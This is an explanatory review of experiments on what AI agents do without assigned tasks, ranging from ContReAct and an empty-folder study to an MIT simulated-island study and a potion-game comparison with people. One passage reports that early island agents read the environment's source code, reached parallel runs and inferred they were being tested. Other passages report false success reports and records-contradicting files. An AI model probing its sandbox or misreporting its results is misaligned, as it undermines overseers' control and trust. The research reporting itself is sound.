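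Other agents mostly produced more of the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 122,729 web pages about animal welfare, and GLM-5.2 listed 81,364 "patterns" of AI wellbeing. The organizers' goals called for maximizing something, so agents had some reason to count, and a count always gave them something to do next. Agents had behaved similarly in April, when AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the number of "secrets" in its virtual garden from 165 to 600,000 in two days. Nobody could explore that many, but the instructions for that project had also asked agents to keep expanding.

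For part of the summer, software sent a message to any agent that appeared idle. It often messaged agents that had a good reason to wait, and Binksmith switched it off in August. By November many agents had settled into standby or a fixed routine, while a few were still producing work at full speed. On the last day the agents posted their final totals and waited for a new goal, though Binksmith had told them that one was coming.

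## Agents told to do whatever they want

The agents in the AI Village had other agents to work with, months of notes and a message from the organizers at the start of each free week. In an earlier experiment in 2025, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, gave agents almost none of this. Each agent worked alone and started with an empty memory, and Szeider told it in the system prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

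Szeider's loop, called ContReAct, keeps running even when the model produces a message with no tool request. The software formats the agent's last output with a template for reflection and planning, then calls the agent again with the result as its next input. Szeider calls each pass a cycle.

The agent had two kinds of tools. It could save short texts in a persistent memory, then list, read, search or delete them. It could also message a human operator, whose reply came back as the result of the tool call, but the operator couldn't write first. The agent had no tool for browsing the web or running a program.

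Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

### Three patterns in 18 runs

All 18 agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted their behavior into three patterns. Some built a project, such as a system for organizing knowledge. Others ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their own next action. The rest philosophized about their own nature. One Claude Opus 4.1 agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself.

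| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The pattern clearly depended on the model. There are $\binom{18}{7} = 31{,}824$ ways to choose which seven runs produce projects, and only 12 of them include all six runs of a given pair of models. With 15 possible pairs, the chance that any two models would account for six of the seven projects by luck is

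$$15 \times \frac{12}{31{,}824} \approx 0.6\%.$$

This doesn't show that each model has a fixed character. Szeider drew the categories from the same runs they describe, and one Grok project, which treated emotions as memory functions, could almost have counted as philosophy. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so three runs from the same prompt tend to start similarly. GPT-5's three projects are therefore less independent than projects by three different people would be.

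### From ant colonies to negative pheromones

In one run, o3 gave itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and chose to start with ant colonies. Ants leave a chemical on their path that other ants tend to follow and that gradually evaporates. The chemical builds up faster on short routes, so the colony comes to favor them. Programmers imitate this with simulated ants to find short routes through a network.

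While studying how these algorithms fail, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" that would mark routes to avoid. In simplified form, the attraction of a route would be

$$A = \frac{\tau_+}{1 + \tau_-^{\,\gamma}},$$

where $\tau_+$ is the ordinary pheromone, $\tau_-$ is the negative kind, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly a warning counts. If $\tau_+ = 4$ and there is no warning, the attraction is 4. A warning of $\tau_- = 3$ with $\gamma = 2$ cuts it to 0.4.

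The agent spent the third to fifth cycles developing this idea into detailed pseudocode. In the next two, it analyzed a two-route network to find out when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. It also connected the warnings to reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that guides a learner with extra rewards and penalties along the way. It then designed a grid-world experiment and wrote a Python script for it.

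The agent couldn't run the script, so it used its last cycle to reason through the code. It predicted that simulated agents with the warnings would fail far less often, and it found four bugs, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero. The run ended before it could fix them.

Here an agent picked a subject, broke the work into parts, stuck with it for ten cycles and found faults in its own result. It had little or no help, as o3 sent the operator fewer than one message per run on average. Skeptics doubt that a language model can do these things without an assignment.

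However, the result was closer to a good student's project proposal than to substantive work, because nobody could use it yet. The prediction was a guess about a program that had never run, although the agent did label it a thought experiment. The idea wasn't new either. Computer scientists had published ant colony algorithms with "anti-pheromone" by 2002, but the agent had no way to look them up.

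The agent could have messaged the operator to ask for a way to run its code, as a programmer without a computer probably would have done on the first day. Szeider reports that none of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities.

### How much of the behavior was unprompted

Szeider describes the behavior as unprompted and, in the later lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), summed up the conditions as "No task, no goal, no audience." But the system prompt introduced the agent as one "designed for continuous exploration" and added that it must "proactively choose what to explore." The objective that o3 set itself repeats two of those words and is close to a paraphrase of its instructions, although the prompt did not mention ants.

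The rest of the prompt described the agent's own cycles, memories, private notes and operator. It didn't mention anyone with a problem to solve. Eleven of the 18 agents then made themselves their subject, which is less surprising given that the prompt covered little else. The AI Village's agents probably built a museum about the Village for much the same reason.

The operator also influenced some runs. One Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to investigate. It then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition, supplied examples when asked and helped it work out what its "environment" was. The agent used these answers to build a model of itself, which it tested by predicting that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and called the failed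 prediction a "fascinating result". In an Opus run, the operator challenged a connection the agent had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories.

The models that examined their own nature also wrote to the operator most. Sonnet averaged 8.3 messages per run, Opus 7.7 and Gemini 5.3, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5, 2.0 for Grok and 0.7 for o3. Because the last three wrote so rarely, the operator's replies can't account for most of the projects, but they may have prolonged some of the philosophical inquiry. Agents' questions about their own existence could also have prompted the messages, since the operator was an obvious person to ask.

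*What Claude does when the conversation never ends* describes an informal trial that had a similar result with even heavier prompting. A hobbyist gave Claude web access, no task and one of four personalities, including a pessimist and an "emotional Dostoyevsky". All four versions took up questions about AI and existence within five turns. However, the software made Claude's existence an obvious topic by telling it that the conversation would never end, asking it to keep a journal, and sending it messages about the time of day and how energetic it felt.

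We also can't learn much about agents' motivation from what they report about themselves. The Gemini agent, for example, wrote of a "sense of accomplishment". Szeider's lecture describes follow-up work in which four models attempted an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was as they worked. Some had a tool that supposedly restored their "equilibrium" but only returned a reassuring message. After using it, they lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. Reports that change so easily with the wording around them are poor evidence that an agent chose its topic out of curiosity or anything like it.

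### Agents that read the files and did nothing

With less prompting, agents may not start anything. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models prompts such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." Each agent could read and write files in a folder of realistic records from one of four public services, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward staffing plan. The folders contained work that needed doing, such as proposals waiting for review and gaps in the data, and their contents changed only if the agent changed them.

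The agents opened the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 open-ended runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs they wrote nothing and continued until they reached the limit of 50 turns or ran out of time. They spent over a quarter of all turns rereading files. The models were able to write files, because they produced something in 86.0% of runs when prompted for a short summary.

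The models produced something in 16.0% of runs in a nearly empty folder, and context made little difference to this overall rate. It did seem to help Claude Sonnet 4, the only model Szeider had also tested. Sonnet 4 produced something in 10.7% of its runs without the records and 32.2% with them.

These results differ from Szeider's partly because the two studies measured different things. Szeider had no category for agents that achieved nothing, so ten cycles of reflection counted as a pattern of behavior. Szeider's software also prompted agents for a plan after every cycle, which Kozachek and Srivastava did not do. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs with records, the agent stated that it needed an instruction but had no tool for asking anyone, so some of the idleness may come from the set-up.

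A slightly more pointed prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," hardly changed what nine of the models did. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test because Sonnet 4 was no longer available. It worked on at least one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs, but also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. Newer models may be much better at finding work in a folder than at doing it accurately.

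### Calculators and prime checkers

Nachkov and colleagues built task selection into their agent's software so that it would always have a task. At the start of each run, the agent read any message from the user, and then an automatic message told it to generate a task. The agent solved the task and saved a summary to a file that it could read in later runs. Cloos and colleagues point out that, by contrast, nobody told their own agents to invent tasks. Since Nachkov and colleagues' agent had to choose a task, their experiment only shows what it chose.

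The agent chose programming exercises. Besides the calculator and the password generator, it wrote a prime number checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognize perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to training, because such programs are common in tutorials and textbooks.

Poor memory explains some of the repetition. Sometimes the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, or it saved the answer without the question, and in the next run it proposed the same task again. The tasks were most varied when the researchers told it to store each task together with the action it had taken and the outcome. Poor memory doesn't explain why the agent chose tasks such as writing a prime checker in the first place, though.

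The agent's behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It looked through the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged curiosity, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user suggested something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the suggestion, so the effect soon wore off.

The model, Qwen3-4B, has about four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. It followed long, detailed instructions reliably but gave up early on vague ones. It could find the source code of "the agent" in its folder and answer questions about it, but apparently didn't recognize that code as its own. A larger model might remember more and explore better. The researchers did not count how often each behavior occurred, so their results are best treated as a list of ways a small model can fail.

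### What models write from almost nothing

If an agent's context gives it no direction, what it does depends mostly on its training. Kwon and Zou (2026) tested this in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* by generating 256,000 texts with 16 open models, starting each text with one of 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down."

They also left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's words from the model's. With the template in place, the models often just asked what the user wanted to talk about. Without it, each family of models had favorite subjects:

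| Model family | Characteristic output |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%) |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%, more than any other family) |
| Qwen | Many multiple-choice exam questions |

Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from its training data. Programming and mathematics were among the top five subjects for every model family, which fits the tasks Nachkov's Qwen agent set itself.

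The subjects a model writes about most are a poor measure of its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other models on legal tests. Similarly, an agent that writes a calculator when given no task may be able to write a much better program on request.

More capable models also fall back on familiar projects. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes many runs in which coding agents started with a clean computer and no goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app, the standard practice project in programming tutorials. The programming language sometimes varied between runs.

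Such consistency doesn't require a strong preference. If a model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a single token settled the choice of project, with a 10% probability for the to-do app and 1% for each of 90 alternatives. The agent would build the to-do app 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 99.9% of the time at 0.2. Ou did not systematically control the temperature, so we can't tell how strongly either model leaned toward its project.

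Ou suggests that Claude's training may have given it a taste for self-organizing systems, beyond a tendency to repeat what is common. One of Szeider's Opus agents also turned to the Game of Life while thinking about emergence, which slightly supports this. But the Game of Life is also a popular programming exercise, and Ou acknowledges that a computer with a terminal already suggests writing code.

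### Running the loop for longer

Ou let each agent continue past its familiar first project for 42 rounds, and in each round it chose a new goal based on what it had already built. By the end, neither program was maintainable. Claude had put everything into one file tens of thousands of lines long, while Codex had divided its app into separate parts too early and could no longer keep track of how they depended on each other.

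Adding an agent to set the goals and others to test and document the work did not solve the problem. Ou ran a team like this for a week on an existing program. The early contributions were useful, but the changes shrank until the agents were renaming variables and handling cases that would never occur, and they never proposed rethinking the design.

Conversations between models narrow in a similar way. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had groups of three model instances talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. To track the meaning of the conversation, the researchers converted each stretch of text into a vector and measured the distance between two stretches as

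$$d = 1 - \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors. The models kept introducing new words, but the average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. Discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

Raising the temperature did not help. When Kong and colleagues increased it from 0 to 2 for the model Phi-4, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance it traveled in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. They tried 13 remedies, including mixing different models and inserting outside material every 30 rounds, and none reliably widened the conversation. A single model fed its own output slowed down in much the same way, which suggests that Szeider's agents might have started repeating themselves if they had run for hundreds of cycles.

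These models could only produce text, however. They could not test an idea and get an unexpected result, as an agent can when it runs a program or acts in a simulated world.

In Ou's trials, briefly telling Claude how to divide its effort visibly changed its work. Ou ran the agent twice from the same starting point. Without guidance, it kept adding shallow features to its life simulator, such as another display mode or a panel of statistics. When told to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring, it moved on to more advanced mathematics and began simulating life in continuous space instead of on a grid. This is a single comparison, and a person had to supply the rule, but the rule didn't specify a topic or goal.

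## Coding agents left for thirty hours on a simulated island

In 2026, Cloos and colleagues at MIT studied what agents do in a simulated world when nobody gives them a task. They put a coding agent in control of a body on a small digital island and recorded it for 30 hours, then gave it several tasks to find out whether it had learned anything.

### The island and its software

The island has platforms of different heights, twelve small cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform, the Spire, is 20 meters high. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) reports that the researchers deliberately left the Spire's top just out of reach.

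An agent's six commands let it move to a point, jump, stop, pick up an object, place it or throw it. It receives a text list of the position, size, shape and color of everything on the island, but no images. The simulation follows ordinary physics, with one addition left out of the instructions: new cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force. Anything that falls into the ocean is gone until the next reset.

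Every hour, the software clears the agent's context window and resets the island. The agent keeps only its files, which include a log of what happened, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written. Five minutes before each reset, the agent receives an instruction to update its memory. Cloos and colleagues added the resets because without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

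The software opens each session with "Begin" and, whenever the agent ends its turn, replies "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A file called SOUL.md describes the agent, nicknamed Eko, as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. People set no specific goal and did not provide a check on the result, but the software supplied every prompt to continue, and the file suggested a general direction.

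The researchers ran several models this way:

| Model | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without the curiosity file | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 |

Nobody intervened during a run. The researchers also cut each agent off from the internet and the other runs, after some early agents read the island's source code or came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. Others inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

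### One agent's thirty hours

Agent 9, which ran on Opus 4.7, decided in its first hour to climb the Spire, but failed. In the second hour it found a mistake in its notes, which stated that the rock could not be placed anywhere. It tried placing the rock again from a higher position and succeeded. It then carried the rock up to a platform beside the Spire, stacked two cubes on it, climbed the stack and jumped across.

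An hour later it threw the rock and noticed an extra cube. It threw the rock three more times, watched the number of cubes rise each time, and recorded that it now had an unlimited supply. It could now build things that needed more than the original twelve cubes, and in the fourth hour it spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 cubes.

The agent had picked a goal, worked out the steps, and returned to the goal after a failure and a reset. It could also check its own results, because the island gave it a height reading after every move. A shop's bank balance gives similar feedback but can take weeks to show the effect of a decision, whereas the agent knew within seconds whether a jump had worked.

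In the fifth hour the agent threw the ring into the ocean and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to it. The next reset brought the ring back, and in hours 10 and 11 the agent used it as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. From hour 15 onward it laid a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. After finishing a spiral galaxy in hour 17, it wrote that it was resting on the edge. When prompted to continue, it replied several times with a single dot.

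The resets may have encouraged this routine. Every session began with the same twelve cubes and nothing left from earlier sessions, so the agent could never add to what it had built the hour before. It could finish a pattern that took less than an hour before the next reset, and it always had another shape to try.

### How identical starts led to different lives

All 13 Opus agents started with the same island and files but soon behaved differently. A model chooses its words partly at random, so two agents may try different things in the first hour. Each agent then writes down what it tried, and the software puts those notes into every later session, so a small early difference can grow.

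Agent 12 is the clearest example. It measured a jump, found it had risen about two centimeters, and recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, adding advice not to waste time trying. The other agents regularly jumped onto platforms, but agent 12 never got onto one. Perhaps it had read its position too early in the jump.

The agent spent most of its time drawing with the cubes. At the start of each session it looked through a list of its earlier figures and picked something new, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. It also wrote programs to lay the cubes out. The one for a Christmas tree planned a path around the parts it had already placed.

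Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 13 tried to put a cube on each of the eleven platforms in one session, which it called the "Grand Slam". Wright recounts that after agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the ocean, it built a memorial and walked around it, and later made a temple with an obelisk and an altar.

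Some agents also spent time doing nothing, especially agents 11 and 12. RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese repost of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that agents often stood still until the automatic message to continue arrived. Some of the activity might not have happened without these messages.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less, although they had the same island, curiosity file and messages. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported drawing on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or organizing their files. The models ran in different coding software, which could explain part of the difference.

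### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behavior resembles play, in four ways that they take from research on animals and people:

| Sign | Example from an Opus agent |
|---|---|
| Making up rules and challenges | Hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground |
| Returning to an activity with variations | Drawing a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions |
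| Make-believe | Standing among cubes laid out as a clock face, as the hour hand, at four o'clock |
| Pursuing goals for their own sake and holding them lightly | Canceling its own juggling record and trying again under stricter rules |

The juggling episode is also good evidence that an agent can check its own work. Agent 10 wanted to keep two blocks in the air. Its program reported ten successful rounds, so it recorded the achievement and built a monument to it. It then tried 50 rounds, and the program reported success after 2.4 seconds.

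The agent noticed that this was impossible, because one throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been grabbing each block again before it left the agent's reach. The agent corrected its notes, lengthened the wait between rounds and completed ten real ones in 30.7 seconds. It had accepted the same false success earlier in the hour, when the numbers looked less strange. The second time, it had help from the duration of a throw, a fact about the island that did not come from the faulty program.

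#### A language model as the judge

To compare models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read the records of three runs at a time, one each from Opus 4.7, Sonnet and Haiku, without telling it which model produced which record. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every sign of play. For make-believe, an agent that sat in a box and rowed it like a boat would score 50, and one that acted out a whole space flight would score 100. Over the first ten hours, the Opus 4.7 agents' total on each sign was about five times that of the Haiku agents.

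Each total is the sum of an agent's episode scores, so an agent can get a high total just by being more active. In a separate analysis of the 30-hour runs, a judge found 495 episodes of play in the 13 Opus runs (an average of 38 per agent), 75 in the five GPT-5.5 runs (15 per agent) and 112 in the five Kimi runs (22 per agent).

The judge also came from the same family of models as the Claude agents, and may share their tendency to read a story into an arrangement of blocks. It was told to score actions and use the agent's words only to interpret them, but four cubes in a diamond are a memorial only because the agent calls them one. A useful control would be to have the judge rate agents working on assigned tasks. If those agents scored nearly as high, the four signs would be weak evidence that an agent had chosen its own activity.

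Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee whose work supplied some of the criteria, agrees that the agents meet some of them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but more cautious. In Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), Yiu thinks the agents may be "just trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans."

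In an article reposted by RFID世界网, Nathan Cloos concedes that the agents could just be role-playing, but points out that this also helped them learn. For the question of independence, the learning matters more than whether the play was genuine, because an agent that only acts out curiosity may still acquire a useful skill.

### Testing what the agents had learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the same four tasks to the 13 Opus agents and to 13 new agents on the same model. Each agent had one hour per task on a fresh copy of the island. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the groups differed only in what their memory files contained.

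| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
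| Build the tallest single tower | Similar, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar, with nobody as low as 4 |

An agent needs 80 cubes to build 16 five-cube towers. Only 12 are already available, so the agent has to make at least 68 with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had already discovered how to make cubes this way.

Ten of the 26 agents built more than two towers. If experience made no difference, the chance that at least eight of those ten would be in the experienced group is

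$$\frac{\binom{13}{8}\binom{13}{2}+\binom{13}{9}\binom{13}{1}+\binom{13}{10}\binom{13}{0}}{\binom{26}{10}} \approx 2\%.$$

This result is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, and the experienced agents also did better on both Spire tasks. For the tallest tower, an hour may be long enough for a new agent to learn what it needs.

One inexperienced agent discovered the rock's effect during its hour of tower building. It had finished two towers and declared the goal met because it mistakenly thought two was the maximum. It then kept exploring, probably because the software told it to continue, and climbed a platform to fetch the rock as "a fun challenge" rather than to build more towers. After it set the rock down, it noticed a new cube nearby. It threw the rock to see what would happen, got more cubes and eventually built five towers.

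#### A trick the designers did not know about

The throwing task depends on an unplanned effect. An agent standing on the ground can throw a block no higher than about 19.55 meters, just short of the Spire's 20, but the block goes much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. Six of the 13 Opus agents discovered this during their free time.

Agent 1 worked out why. It threw a block on the way up and expected it to reach about 26 meters, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, despite being released from higher up. The agent wrote down this prediction and tested it, and the block reached 16.27 meters.

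The island's code confirms the idea. The velocity of a thrown object is

$$\vec{v}_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat{d} + 6\,\hat{y} + 0.35\,\vec{v}_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the speed of the throw (at most 10), $\hat{d}$ is its direction and $\hat{y}$ points up. A full-strength upward throw from the ground therefore starts at 16 meters per second. If the agent is rising at 10 meters per second, it starts at 19.5, and if the agent is falling at that speed, it starts at 12.5. OpenAI's Codex had added the last term while writing the code for the island, and the researchers had not asked for it.

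This is a real experiment because its prediction could have been wrong. The agents were less careful elsewhere. One concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because it was aerodynamic, but the island doesn't simulate air.

None of the Sonnet or Haiku agents discovered the throwing trick. But they had only ten hours, and only three of the 13 Opus agents found it in that time, so this is weak evidence that the larger model is better at such discoveries.

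### Editing the agents' memories

To test whether the notes had caused the improvement, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's memory files. They then ran the edited and original versions five times each on all four tasks.

- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. The number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, and its scores on the other tasks did not change.
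- Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing during a jump. It took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds, but it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.
- Agent 7 lost a false belief, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position. Its towers became significantly taller.

This is strong evidence that the skills were stored in the written notes. Deleting a few relevant passages removed one ability and left the others intact, which would be hard to explain if the experienced agents were better for some general reason, such as having longer prompts. But the researchers edited the memories of only three agents, which they chose themselves. Running an edited agent five times makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show that other agents' notes would work the same way.

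#### When the notes are wrong

False beliefs are a serious problem for agents that learn this way, because a false note can keep an agent from finding the evidence against it. Agent 12 had written itself a note not to bother jumping onto platforms, so it never saw a jump succeed. It still had not climbed a platform when the researchers gave it tasks involving the Spire.

The memory file included instructions to mark uncertain claims and correct disproven ones. These instructions didn't help agent 12, which had labeled its mistake "verified". Agent 9 recovered from a similar error only because it happened to try placing the rock again.

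Agent 1 did better, because it rechecked its own measurements. In hour 7 it paused to watch the simulation's clock and found it running at about a tenth of the speed in its notes. It then repeated some of its other "verified" measurements and found another error, in its jump height. Nobody had asked for this review, and an agent working alone for months would need to do this kind of maintenance.

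Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share discoveries and beliefs, since each tended to make different mistakes. Agent 12 would have benefited from seeing another agent's climbing notes. But sharing can also spread errors, as it did in the AI Village when one agent's imaginary list of 93 contacts misled the whole group. Agents would need to test what they read before relying on it.

### How much the curiosity file mattered

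An agent that has been told it loves exploring may explore because of that description. The five Opus runs without SOUL.md test this possibility. Their shortened system prompt included only the location of the agent's files, a note that the files would persist, and directions for getting the island's instructions. Cloos and colleagues found no clear difference in the range of activities, and these agents also built, climbed and drew.

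GPT-5.5 and Kimi had the curiosity file and did much less. Together, these results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the description of its personality. But a moderate effect could easily go undetected in five runs, and the comparison measured which activities the agents took up, not how well they learned.

The shorter prompt still left a lot of guidance in place. The memory file had instructions to record techniques and a label for hypotheses, with a reminder to note what would confirm or refute each one. These instructions give an agent a good reason to run experiments. The list of commands for picking up, placing and throwing objects also suggests things to do with twelve cubes.

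More importantly, every run kept the automatic messages telling agents to continue. Opus agents often ended their turns, and without these messages each session might have ended in minutes. The hourly "Begin" would then have restarted them up to 30 times. Running the experiment without the messages to continue would show how much the agents do before they stop, which the current results don't show. Cloos and colleagues expect this support to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks, and Opus 4.7 is no longer among the newest models.

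Agents in text-only experiments had similar freedom and sometimes similar prompting, but many wrote about their own existence. The island agents had objects to handle and saw the results of their actions at once. This probably helped keep them from focusing on themselves, although agent 9 still drifted into a routine.

### From play to useful work

The agents chose what to practice during the 30 hours, but the researchers decided which skills counted. The constellation made of simulated cubes had no practical use. The agents' notes became useful once a person assigned a task that the notes happened to help with.

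An agent could gain a similar head start at a company. Before its first assignment, it might spend a day exploring a copy of the company's software, running programs and recording what breaks. Its notes could supply some of the context a person would otherwise have to explain. Free exploration is more likely to help in this way than to produce something valuable directly, and it would suit companies where the agent will work for a long time.

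Such learning is easier on the island than it would be in most workplaces. The island is small, and its few objects can be combined in a limited number of ways, so an agent that tries things at random has a good chance of finding what the tests require. A large codebase contains far more to study, most of it irrelevant to the next assignment. The researchers also tested the agents on the same island where they had played, so the experiment doesn't show whether anything they learned would help elsewhere.

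It is also unclear whether play is a better use of 30 hours than practice, because the inexperienced agents had spent no time on the island. A stronger test would include agents that spent 30 hours building towers, and others told to write the best possible guide to the island. If the guide writers did as well as the players on all four tasks, people could get the same benefit with one sentence of direction.

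Mistakes on the island also did little lasting harm. A ring lost in the ocean came back within the hour, while an agent exploring a real company's systems could delete something permanently. Cloos and colleagues recommend letting agents play only in isolated environments where everything is recorded. A company would have to build a realistic copy of its own systems to get the same protection. All the island runs together cost only about $8,000 in model fees.

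## How models and people choose what to learn

The island experiment had no human participants, so its agents' varied activities can't show whether models choose goals as people do. A fair comparison needs a task that people and models can do under nearly the same rules. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a task, which 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley, played online. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gave it to five language models, running each model 50 times.

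### The potion game

The player is an alchemist with four basic ingredients: a frog, mushrooms, a horseshoe and a butterfly. On each turn the player picks one of six potions and adds ingredients one at a time. If the whole sequence is right, the flask fills. Otherwise it stays empty, with no hint about which ingredient was wrong.

Some of the recipes have links that the game does not reveal:

| Potion | Ingredients | Possible orders | Hidden link |
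|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two basic ingredients | 12 | |
| 2 | The other two basic ingredients | 12 | |
| 3 | Four basic ingredients | 24 | Recipe 1 followed by recipe 2 |
| 4 | Four basic ingredients | 24 | None with recipes 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Two finished potions | 12 | Potion 1 followed by potion 2 |
| 6 | Two finished potions | 12 | Two potions not on the menu, whose recipes together make up recipe 4 |

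A player who has solved potions 1 and 2 and suspects a link can therefore get potion 3 on the first try.

The game starts with 12 practice turns on assigned potions. Players then choose freely for six blocks of 24 turns. The game ends with an unannounced test, in which players get four tries at each potion and no feedback. The test adds two new potions, the two halves of recipe 4.

Learning everything is quite feasible. Trying every possible order for every potion would take at most

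$$4 \times 12 + 2 \times 24 = 96$$

turns, so a methodical player with a good memory would have at least 48 of the 144 free turns to spare. The models didn't even need a good memory, because the software put the record of all earlier turns into each prompt.

### The entropy of goal choice

To measure how widely a player spread the free choices, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$, the entropy is

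$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i .$$

A player who always chooses the same potion has one share of 1 and an entropy of 0. Choosing all six equally often gives $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, the maximum. Splitting the turns evenly between two potions gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. More generally, $e^H$ is the number of equally popular potions that would produce the same entropy, which makes the averages easier to read:

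| Player | Entropy | Equivalent number of potions | Success on free turns | Test score on the six potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |

Centaur is a model that researchers trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

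### One potion, 144 times

The median GPT-5 run had an entropy of 0 and a success rate of 100%, so GPT-5 had apparently found a working recipe during practice and then made the same potion on every free turn. Qwen usually did much the same once it had a working recipe.

This strategy filled a lot of flasks, but it was terrible preparation for the test. Suppose that a player knows one two-ingredient recipe and guesses the rest, which are three potions with 12 possible orders and two with 24. The expected score is

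$$\frac{1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{12} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{24}}{6} \approx 22\%,$$

exactly GPT-5's average. After 144 turns of practice, it did no better on the test than a player who had learned one recipe and nothing else.

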